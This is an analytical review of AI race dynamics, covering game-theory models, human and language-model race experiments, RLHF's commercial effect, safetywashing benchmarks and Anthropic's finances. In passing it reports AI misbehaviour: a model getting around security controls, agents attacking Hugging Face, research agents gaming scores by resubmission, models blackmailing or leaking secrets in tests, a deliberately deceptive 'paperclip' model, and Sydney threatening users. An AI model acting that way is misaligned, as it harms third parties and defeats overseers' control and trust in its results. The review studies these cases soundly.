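Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". In the example where AGI is worth 25, leading is normally better than following by 10. If a developer puts its own chance of safety at 80% and its rival's at 70%, and counts disaster as a loss of 100, the advantage rises to 20. With a loss of 1,000, it rises to 110. A developer that thinks it is safer than its rival therefore has more reason to hurry the more it fears disaster. Amodei's claim that Anthropic can reduce overall risk by taking part has the same structure. Two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, and both then speed up even though at least one is wrong.

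The formula can also favour holding back. In the original example, a developer that thought its rival was ten percentage points safer would gain nothing by leading, and would hold back if the disaster were any worse. The model therefore predicts racing among developers who distrust each other, not among all who fear disaster.

Tan also predicts that a limited accident, or "warning shot", won't stop the race, because the winner would still take everything. OpenAI's delay in September 2026, after an internal model got around its security controls, is some evidence against the strongest version of that claim. But the delay was temporary, and Tan's model concerns the final decision to deploy AGI rather than earlier pauses in training.

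### People playing the race

These models assume that players calculate well. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead paid pairs of people online to play competing companies. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points in the round itself. Against a Safe rival, it earned 2.4 points, compared with 1 for Safe, and against an Unsafe rival, it earned 2, compared with 0.6 for Safe. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a game would last nine rounds on average. The company furthest ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied companies split them.

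Unsafe choices created a risk of a setback that wiped out everything the player had earned. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, so a player who finished behind kept their small payments from each round.

In a nine-round race, a company that always chooses Safe travels 9.0 steps, while one that always chooses Unsafe travels 13.5. At the highest risk level, each Unsafe choice adds 10 percentage points to the chance of losing everything. The table gives the average total for a company that makes the same choice in all nine rounds.

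| Player's choice | Rival's choice | Steps, player and rival | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 9.0 and 9.0 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 13.5 and 9.0 | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 9.0 and 13.5 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 13.5 and 13.5 | 61 | 27 | 6.8 |

At the 60% and 90% risk levels, a player facing a Safe rival does better by always choosing Safe than by always choosing Unsafe. Against an Unsafe rival, always choosing Unsafe is better at every risk level, even with a 90% chance of losing everything, because a player who stays Safe has almost nothing to lose. Mixing the two can be better still. A player who chooses Unsafe once in nine choices beats a rival who always chooses Safe, by 9.5 steps to 9.0. At the highest risk level, that player has a 10% chance of a setback and expects about 99 points, compared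 with 59 for staying Safe. It isn't surprising that people in all three groups often chose Unsafe.

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338, after excluding those who failed a comprehension test, ran out of time or lost their partner, among other reasons. The two main predictions they registered before collecting data were that people would choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that people's general appetite for risk would affect their choices. They found neither effect. They added the 10% group later, and the paper reports the result for that group inconsistently. According to one caption, people played Unsafe more often at the two higher risk levels than at 10%, but the regression estimates and the discussion indicate that they played it less often.

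The findings that gave the paper its title came from looking through the data afterwards. The clearest is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after a rival had done so. For a player who had just chosen Safe, with the two in a typical position, the odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round were nearly twice as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe.

The evidence about falling behind is much weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each extra step behind. This result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048) when the analysis accounted for each player's first move, and not significant (*p* = 0.113) when it didn't. When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimate was reversed, with players more likely to choose Unsafe when ahead. A simpler analysis, which assumed that position had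 the same effect regardless of the players' previous choices, found no tendency for trailing players to be less safe.

The rules give a trailing player a good reason to gamble. A player half a step behind will miss the prize unless they catch up, and one Unsafe round against a Safe rival closes the gap. If the gamble fails to close it, they finish behind and face no risk of a setback, since that risk applies only to players who get a share of the prize. Players in front have more to lose, because every further Unsafe choice endangers a winning position.

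The experiment used a private risk, which hit only the player who had taken it, so it didn't test the common hazard at the centre of the mathematical models. An AI company that falls behind has no such protection from its rivals' risks. Every player also had a rival, and without a comparison group developing alone, the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play came from competition and how much from the higher payments. A player's position depended on everything both players had done earlier, so Fernández Domingos and Han describe their results as associations rather than causal effects.

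The laboratory game suggests that people respond more to seeing a rival take risks than to a change in the maximum risk from 60% to 90%. But it tested one set of incentives in isolation, so it can't show what a chief executive would do with billions of dollars, a board and a regulator to consider, or how a company of thousands would respond over several years. Most participants were probably from outside the industry, and 44% were South African. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, gave Han funding for research on this subject.

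### Language models playing the same race

AI companies increasingly use AI models in their own work, so it is useful to know how the models behave in a race. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player game under the same three levels of risk, and added races with three to five companies. Fernández Domingos and Han also worked on this study.

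The models had no common strategy. Two models could choose Unsafe about equally often yet respond quite differently to risk, to a rival's last move or to being behind. The human pattern of matching a rival's last move therefore didn't generally hold for the models. How often they chose Unsafe also didn't rise or fall steadily as the number of companies grew.

That last result is poor evidence of how the AI industry's size affects safety, because adding companies also changed the payoffs. If everyone chose Safe, each company earned 1 point a round in a two-player race, nothing in a four-player race and −0.2 in a five-player race. If everyone chose Unsafe in the five-player race, each earned 0.8. A model that became less safe in a larger group might have been responding to the additional rivals or to the lower payoff for choosing Safe.

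Pham and colleagues checked more carefully than most researchers whether the models playing their game understood it, testing them separately on the rules, the state of the race and the calculation of payoffs. Models that recalled the rules well were sometimes bad at tracking the race or calculating their expected payoffs. Giving a model the correct arithmetic or relabelling the two choices could change what it did later, although the game was the same. A choice that looks like fear of falling behind may therefore come from an arithmetic mistake or a reaction to the wording of a label. The researchers limit their conclusions to the models, prompts and settings they tested.

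### How well the assumptions fit real companies

The models explain how developers could keep racing even if they would all prefer a slower race. They explain the race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google only if their assumptions hold for these companies, and some of the assumptions fit much better than others.

A fixed pool of resources is realistic for a few months at a time. When Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, it presumably took many of them away from other work. Over several years the pool can grow, because new companies attract money that might not have gone to their rivals. In the simplified contest above, if every new firm brought as much as each of the original two had, the chance of disaster would rise only from 20% with two firms to 25% with three and 27% with four. Reaching AGI would always have a positive expected value, so there would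 be no critical number of firms. The effect of founding another AI company depends partly on where its investors would otherwise have put their money, which nobody can observe.

The market so far has fit the assumption of one winner poorly. The lead in model capability has passed between companies, the leaders of 2026 were only a few months apart, and a company in second place still had customers. In Tan's model, if a follower could count on 20% of the prize, the value at which racing becomes worthwhile would rise from 12.5 to about 21 in the example above. With a 40% share, it would rise to 62.5, the level a planner would choose.

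Defenders of the assumption can reply that AGI would differ from an ordinary product, because an AI that speeds up research on its own successors might turn a three-month lead into one that no rival could close. Evidence from the 2026 market can't settle this, because nobody has built such a system. But how developers behave depends on how many of them believe it. A company that expects to share the market has much less reason to take a risk for a short lead than one that expects the first AGI to be the last important invention.

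Developers don't always have to trade speed against safety, as InstructGPT's training and Fable 5's broad filters showed. Extra development time also has commercial value. Qi's *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* assumes that a model's quality improves the longer its developer works on it. But some safety work still takes time and computing power that customers won't pay for, and models of the race describe that work best.

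Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's precautions in their model. The model therefore undervalues safety work by companies that lose the race, since a good technique they publish can make a rival's AGI safer. It also leaves out the danger that a careless company in third place could cause a disaster before anyone reaches AGI.

The hardest assumption to check is that developers fear disaster. A company that fears disaster but is trapped in the race would release models as fast as it could, and so would a company that thinks the risk is small. Their attitudes to regulation might distinguish them. Bueno de Mesquita argues that companies may support common rules out of self-interest, because rules would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. A trapped company should welcome a binding limit on everyone, at least if it expects its rivals to obey. Public appeals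 for regulation don't commit a company to anything, so what it does when legislators propose an actual rule is better evidence. Alex Bores has accused OpenAI of working to weaken state proposals for mandatory audits. If the accusation is accurate, it counts against the idea that OpenAI was simply trapped.

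## Whether safety-minded founders and alignment research have sped up AI progress

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic exist partly because people who worried about AI founded or financed them. Alignment researchers also developed a training method that helped turn language models into products. Concern about AI may therefore have sped up its development, though how much depends on how soon others would have done the same things. Models of an AI race leave out the founding of these companies because they assume the competitors already exist.

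### Founders who feared AI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. The next year, Legg told an interviewer that AI was his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. Early investors included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funded research on AI risk, and Elon Musk, who later said he invested to keep an eye on the technology rather than to make money. Google bought the company in 2014.

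OpenAI was founded partly to compete with Google. In a May 2015 email, later made public in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. The two men and several others set up OpenAI as a nonprofit that December. In 2017 the funder now called Coefficient Giving granted it $30 million, mainly to gain some influence over its approach to safety.

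Anthropic was the second AI developer created partly out of distrust of an existing one. Its founders left OpenAI after a dispute with executives there and started the company in 2021, saying they would put safety first. Tallinn led its first funding round, of $124 million.

The field would have attracted money and talent without any of these people. A neural network won a major image-recognition contest in 2012 with no help from DeepMind, and large technology companies were soon hiring the researchers behind such work. It's less clear that the field would have aimed at AGI so early, since few respectable researchers in 2010 named it as their goal. That was probably too long ago to settle, but what happened inside OpenAI between 2018 and 2020 is much better documented.

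### Scaling GPT-2 and GPT-3

Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, and several of Anthropic's other founders worked on them. Safety was much of their motivation. In 2017, one of Amodei's teams taught a simulated figure to do backflips by asking people which of its attempts looked better. He wanted to use the same technique on a model that could discuss human values, but the language models of the time were too weak. In a recorded conversation among Anthropic's founders, he recalls this as the whole reason for making the models bigger. Another founder adds that the safety team wanted to forecast AI trends so that people would take its warnings seriously, and Amodei agrees.

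The forecasting work produced what the team called scaling laws, which relate a language model's performance to its size, the amount of text it learns from and the computing power used to train it. Four of Anthropic's seven founders co-wrote the January 2020 paper that set them out. Anyone who read it could see that spending more on training would probably produce a better model.

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 was more than a hundred times as large. In her book on OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao describes Amodei arguing that the company should scale up as fast as possible but not release the result immediately, so that its lead would give it time to make the model safe. He wanted to use all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, while some colleagues favoured a more gradual approach.

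The best evidence that somebody else would have built GPT-3 at about the same time comes from inside OpenAI. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design that these models use. Alec Radford at OpenAI had then trained one on large amounts of text to make GPT-1, for reasons unrelated to alignment, and his next step was already to make it bigger. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, was keen to test how far transformers would scale, and Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, also wanted something big. If Amodei's group had refused, OpenAI had other people who could have led the work. Google wasn't far behind in research, and announced a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021.

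Google's reaction to GPT-3, however, suggests that OpenAI did speed up progress. Hao reports that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, urged his colleagues to pool their computing power for one giant model, and that the company's leaders agreed only after ChatGPT had alarmed them. A Chinese researcher told her that no team in China could have raised a billion dollars for such a project without a clear idea of the product. Google hesitated for two years even after seeing GPT-3, so it probably wouldn't have moved quickly without that example. Safety researchers also spread the idea of scaling to other companies. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind in 2019 and circulated a memo there on the benefits of scaling language models.

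Some critics guess that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. That seems possible, but it doesn't follow that AGI will arrive a few years earlier. Chips would have kept improving, so a later starter could have made the same progress faster. The most useful evidence would be Google's plans and computing budgets for 2018 to 2022, which would show how large a language model it intended to train before it had a rival to copy. Any proposals by Radford or Sutskever for a larger GPT would help separate the safety group's contribution from OpenAI's.

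### Claude held back, and then Claude 3

Anthropic had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but didn't release it, because it preferred to use the model for its own safety research and worried about setting off a commercial race. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

By holding Claude back, Anthropic delayed the first public assistant of this kind by a few months at most, because OpenAI then released one. It may have delayed the rush of investment by the same few months. It didn't delay the best existing model, since Claude was already trained. Still, the decision is evidence against the view that the founders simply wanted to go faster, because being first with a chatbot turned out to be very valuable.

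Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, and the largest version beat GPT-4 on many of the benchmarks that the company published. Some people in AI safety circles had understood that Anthropic would avoid launches that advanced the frontier, although it had never published a binding promise to do so. They complained that the release was bad for "race dynamics", and people argued over whether Anthropic had changed its mind.

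A company could respond to a rival's release in at least two harmful ways. It might shorten its safety testing to release its own model sooner, or it might move people and computing power from alignment to capabilities. If OpenAI had wanted to bring its next release forward by three months, the time would have come from safety testing or product development, because it couldn't easily have shortened training and still beaten Claude 3. Rushing the tests of a model that wasn't very dangerous might do no damage in itself, but it could become a habit. Alignment researchers don't become capabilities researchers overnight, so the risk of diverting resources was mainly that OpenAI would put its next hires and chips into capabilities.

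Anthropic's defenders had a reasonable case that Claude 3 did little to speed up AI progress. When it was released, GPT-4 was almost a year old and Google had already published comparable results for Gemini Ultra, so OpenAI learned little from it about what was possible. One defender estimated that, in the worst case, Claude 3 gave rivals research ideas that shortened the time to AGI by three months. Defenders also argued that Anthropic's position near the frontier had led OpenAI to do more safety work, an early version of the race to the top.

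After Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, OpenAI took almost a year to release GPT-4.5 and 17 months to release GPT-5, which doesn't suggest that it rushed. But it released its first reasoning model after only six months, and release dates can't show whether it had planned to take longer. Its testing schedules from before and after March 2024 would show that. If OpenAI cut the time for safety tests that spring and gave Claude 3 as the reason, the critics were right that a safety-minded lab can make its rivals hurry, whether or not AGI arrives sooner as a result.

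### From text predictor to assistant

The backflip experiment grew into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became a standard way to train assistants. A raw language model asked to write a letter to a landlord may instead produce a list of similar writing exercises, because that is a plausible continuation of the text. OpenAI's method for InstructGPT, and later ChatGPT, had three steps.

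In supervised fine-tuning, people first write good answers to a set of requests, and the developer then trains the model to imitate those answers. This teaches the model to answer requests, but good examples are slow and expensive to write.

In the second step, the model writes several answers to the same request and people rank them, which is usually easier than writing a better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score *r* that agrees with the rankings. The usual formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

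*P*(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

If A scores one point more than B, people should prefer it 73% of the time. With a two-point gap, the figure is 88%.

In the third step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to the version from the first step. For each answer, the model in effect earns

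*r* − *β* log(*p*new/*p*old)

where *p*new and *p*old are the probabilities that the new and old versions give to that answer, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the model tends to find strange answers that the reward model overrates.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) appealed to alignment researchers because people can recognise behaviour they want without being able to write down a rule for it. That is just as useful to a company with customers to please. The 2017 paper on the technique, which Christiano wrote with Amodei and others, already presented it as practical, since people had to judge less than 1% of what the system did. The InstructGPT results showed that this kind of training could do more for a model's appeal than a hundredfold increase in size. RLHF was an alignment windfall, meaning alignment work that also brought commercial gains, and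 critics complain that those gains were too large.

### Christiano and his critics

Paul Christiano ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team, according to an interview by Filan (2021). In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020 in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He was responding to the criticism that RLHF makes AI systems more useful and profitable, and so hastens dangerous capabilities.

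In the post, he mainly replied that RLHF didn't yet matter much commercially, because imitating good answers worked nearly as well. He expected it to matter more over time, but thought other people would have developed it by then anyway. Safety researchers were also a small part of the field and weren't trying to speed it up, so he thought their accidental contribution to capability should be small. He added that if they avoided everything that made AI useful, they would have little practical experience when they needed to build safer systems. He also argued that holding RLHF back would create an overhang, meaning unused ability in existing models that somebody could release all at once later. He didn't claim that every improvement to RLHF was good for alignment.

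Critics found the first claim hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT's release. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one called RLHF the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment. Others pointed to the better underlying model and the free, easy-to-use interface.

Two OpenAI models allow a rough comparison of supervised fine-tuning, used to train text-davinci-002, with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), used with a reward model to train text-davinci-003. One commenter had seen head-to-head tests that modestly favoured text-davinci-003. Another found text-davinci-002's dialogue unimpressive and ChatGPT's clearly better. Neither observation isolates the effect of RLHF, because the two models may have started from different data. OpenAI also seems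 to have trained text-davinci-002 on answers that people had rated highly, so it too learned from human feedback, though more crudely.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious in early 2023 for insulting and threatening users under the name Sydney, would be a better test if Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. The critic believed it had and called the chatbot "economically unviable", but the claim about its training rested on an outsider's guess.

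The two sides disagreed less about the size of the effect than their tone suggests. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2–5%. The reply accepted that range and estimated that such an increase would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and that the whole release of ChatGPT would bring it forward by one to four. The critic thought this money would speed up AGI three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment. Multiplying one or two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks, which is comparable to Anthropic's six-week delay in 2026. All of these numbers are guesses, and the critic saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race much more than they imply. They also measure the effect of ChatGPT as a whole, and RLHF was only one part of it.

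Christiano's case is strongest on whether others would have developed RLHF anyway. A comment in the same discussion credits ChatGPT to a team under John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded. According to the comment, Schulman would have tried RLHF or something equally good without any push from alignment researchers. If RLHF had not been developed, the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well.

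Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* disputes the general assumption that someone else would soon have made the same advances. It argues that markets pick up good ideas quickly when many informed people compete to find them, but before ChatGPT few researchers worked at the cutting edge and they faced little commercial pressure. A company with no interest in alignment could have built ChatGPT in the nearly two and a half years after GPT-3. The critic in the comments added that Schulman had safety motives, so he was a poor example of what an indifferent researcher would do.

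The origins of the other RLHF teams would help to decide between these views. DeepMind published a chatbot trained on human feedback, Sparrow, in September 2022, but Irving co-wrote the paper, so it doesn't show that the idea would have arisen independently. A team with no such links, working before ChatGPT, would be good evidence for Christiano's view. The value of RLHF is easier to test. A developer could train one copy of a base model on demonstrations and another on rankings, spending the same amount on each kind of data, and see which copy customers would pay for. If customers hardly noticed the difference, RLHF can't have sped up progress much.

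### Safety research measured by capability

A broader worry, beyond RLHF, is that a lot of research done in the name of safety improves capability and little else. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this in the benchmarks that safety researchers used. They use the title word to mean presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. After putting the tests on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most across the models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capability score. They then ranked the models on each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated how closely that ranking matched the ranking by capability.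 A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. They counted anything under 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising stronger AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
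| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Chatbot Arena | Which answers users prefer | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the benchmarks tracked capability closely, but their names were a poor guide to which ones did. For example, two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, differed sharply in their correlation with accuracy. The correlation was 0.96 for the Brier score and 0.20 for calibration error alone. The Brier score adds calibration error to a second term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right. A model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of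 the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time, but the second term is 0.21 for the first model and about 0.05 for the other.

More capable models were more sycophantic and answered more questions about weapons correctly, so a researcher who reduces either problem is working against the general trend. Ren and colleagues recommended that safety researchers concentrate on problems like these, which scaling won't solve by itself.

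The study shows that a company could have raised its score on many safety benchmarks simply by training a larger model. It doesn't show that safety research has sped up AI progress, because it compares finished models. Scores on a benchmark can correlate with capability across 26 models even if a particular safety technique leaves capability unchanged.

Later tests have supported the general warning but have not produced a consistent figure. *PropensityBench* (2025) reported a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' LMArena ratings and how safely they behaved as agents. LMArena was formerly called Chatbot Arena, which Ren and colleagues had counted as an alignment benchmark, so one paper used this ranking by users to measure alignment and the other used it to measure capability.

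*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the new tests, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to other tests of the same concept, though more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Refusal was an exception, because models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, a pattern general ability would not produce. Companies often report only one bias score when they release a model, accuracy on a test called BBQ, which was more closely related to reasoning tests than to other bias tests.

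Desai and colleagues also found that tests with an AI model as judge resembled one another more than tests of the same concept did. Some of the correlations in such studies may therefore reflect how the tests were scored.

The evidence is less settled for agents, which act through tools rather than only answer questions. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that models with more knowledge completed more ordinary tasks, with a correlation of 0.60 across 20 models. In a first group of 21 models, the more knowledgeable ones were also more likely to blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safe behaviour. Across 40 models, that correlation shrank to −0.16, though chance could explain the change. A better test of whether safety work has a separate effect would be to apply one technique to one model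 and measure both safety and capability before and after.

### AI agents that do alignment research

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner made that kind of measurement on a large scale in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Two of the three were at Anthropic, one as a fellow. The team gave AI agents ten alignment failures to reduce in small open models, including deception, sycophancy, hallucination, power seeking and obedience to instructions hidden in documents.

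Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method, wrote a short paper on it before seeing any result, and trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks. The agents could see one another's results and build on them, but they weren't allowed to copy a stronger model's behaviour or train on benchmark questions.

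For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

(new score − original score)/(best possible score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which rewards improvement on every benchmark. Shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.30 but a geometric mean of 0.25, and if any benchmark shows no improvement, the geometric mean is zero. The program disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions.

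For all ten failures, the leading method also improved a safety benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues had paid 28 researchers with AI safety experience to propose methods for seven of the failures, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours for a single attempt that they couldn't test and revise, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents were also much cheaper, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a researcher.

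A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In a further experiment, an agent running the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic had released. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten failures.

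The same system could do capability research, because its benchmarks don't have to be about safety. A developer could have the agents raise scores in mathematics or programming and use the safety tests to disqualify methods with bad side effects, or leave the safety tests out. Chen and colleagues didn't try this, but they warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. A program can check a proof or code in seconds, while a model's tendency to deceive might appear only after days of work. Even the intended use has commercial value, because customers will pay for a model that hallucinates less and ignores hidden instructions.

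The argument that this research does not speed up AI progress is stronger than the same argument about RLHF. In 2017 few companies were trying to train AI systems on human preferences. By 2026 frontier developers already used AI in their capability research, so they had little to learn from a public version designed for small models and half-hour training runs. Smaller developers might gain more, because Chen and colleagues published their code.

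Researchers could test this directly, at low cost by the field's standards. They could give identical agents the same models, hours and processors, ask half to improve the models' mathematical ability and half to reduce deception, and compare the results on unseen tests and larger models. If the gains in mathematics came faster and held up better, publishing such tools would probably help capability more than alignment. If those gains disappeared on larger models while the safety gains remained, alignment researchers would have much less reason to worry about sharing the tools.

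## Why safety-focused companies keep pace with their rivals

Amodei writes that he once asked himself whether to work on advanced AI at all, given its risks. He concluded that the risk depended on how carefully developers built AI and how societies governed it. This is the basis of his claim that Anthropic reduces the overall risk. Anthropic also has other reasons to keep pace with OpenAI and Google, because it depends on customers, suppliers and staff.

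### The argument for staying at the frontier

The first argument for keeping pace is that safety researchers need frontier models, because weaker ones don't show the failures that worry them most. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes how, in 2023, Evan Hubinger and his colleagues at Anthropic were working on a version of Claude with a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" in its answers. They wanted to know whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) would remove the deception, which they could test only on a model capable of keeping a secret. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, thought RLHF might, because simple deception is inefficient.

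In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time weren't capable of significant deception and couldn't act coherently on their own. Hubinger's project is evidence against this argument, since it used a 2023 model to study deception.

Safety researchers need access to a strong model, but that doesn't obviously justify a company being ahead of its rivals. A company three months behind can study nearly the same failures as the leader, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner's automated researchers worked on small open models. Anthropic's case for keeping pace is stronger for experiments that require control of training, because rivals are unlikely to let outsiders retrain their best models to have a secret goal.

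Keeping pace also gives a safety-focused company influence. A successful company can show by example that careful practices are affordable, and the leader gets more attention. Anthropic's own statements differ on how far ahead such a company must be. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays complaints from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, who quotes the company as saying "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei makes a milder claim in a footnote, where he writes that the race to the top still works from behind, though less powerfully. Only the milder claim would let Anthropic drop back for a while without giving up its purpose.

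Finally, rivals copy what attracts staff and customers. Amodei says that when recruits pass on the messages he asks them to, rivals nearly always become more interested in the practice concerned, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals don't have to care about safety for this to work, as long as they want to hire the same engineers.

A longer lead makes Anthropic more influential, but it also accelerates the field, as Amodei concedes, and gives rivals more reason to hurry. The strategy reduces risk only if the extra caution that Anthropic's lead produces in other companies outweighs the extra speed. Amodei says that Anthropic's record validates the strategy, and that the company has often given up revenue or a good part of its lead for its mission. He doesn't compare the extra caution with the extra speed, which would be very difficult, but the practices that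 rivals have copied give some idea of the extra caution.

### Two practices that spread

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under it, the company tests each model for dangerous abilities, such as copying itself or helping a novice make a biological weapon. The results determine the model's risk level, and the company promised not to release a model until its safeguards matched that level. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* calls the policy the first of its kind and reports that other leading AI companies followed with their own. OpenAI published one in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024.

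This is the best example of the race to the top, but Anthropic wasn't the only influence. METR, then called ARC Evals, was urging companies to adopt policies like this, and the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. OpenAI would probably have published something that winter anyway. Anthropic's most likely contribution was a worked example that others could adapt.

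OpenAI responded much faster in September 2026, when Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's. Within days, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match the commitment. That was too soon for OpenAI to have noticed that it was losing recruits, so the public example probably mattered more here than competition for staff. OpenAI also had its own reason to reassure people, because its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. By November, Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators, and the White House had published a voluntary accord that, according to Amodei, advocated similar steps across the industry.

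OpenAI gave up little when Altman made his promise, but keeping it would be harder when an evaluator wanted to publish something the company preferred to keep private.

Both cases suggest that a frontier company can spread safety practices, but neither practice required a rival to slow down. A company can test its models, publish a framework and give outside evaluators access while releasing models as often as before, so the evidence for the race to the top is strongest for measures that barely slow a company down.

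### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's share prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, gives the clearest view of the commercial pressure on the company. The Indian Express (2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, compared with $1.16 billion a year earlier. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year before. Anthropic's net loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge on notes that investors could convert into shares. The operating loss, the gap between revenue and the cost of running the business, was $693 million.

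The larger sums are still to come. Anthropic has to reserve computing power years in advance, before it knows how much its customers will use. The four largest agreements in the prospectus are:

| Supplier | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice after initial periods ending in early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | Anthropic owes most of it whether or not it uses the computing power |
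| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Same |

Estimates of Anthropic's total commitments differ because some agreements are conditional. The L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) puts the total at roughly $500 billion. The New York Times counted up to $807 billion over the coming decade by including deals whose final cost depends on factors such as how much capacity the supplier delivers. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that an amended filing in November put purchase and lease commitments at about $895 billion.

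Anthropic can easily afford a short delay. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised another $107.3 billion when it went public in November. Only about $70 billion of its commitments fell due within twelve months, so it could pay the first year's bills without selling anything.

After the first year, Anthropic needs to grow to pay for its contracts. The German article *Anthropic-IPO* gives a slightly higher total for them of $901 billion, with about $452 billion due by the end of 2030, including about $71 billion in the first year. The remaining $381 billion, spread over three and a quarter years, comes to about $117 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year. Its sales would have to rise by about 70% to cover these contracts, before paying any salaries. At the third quarter's growth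 rate of 47%, that would take less than six months, but if growth stopped, the company would eventually run out of money.

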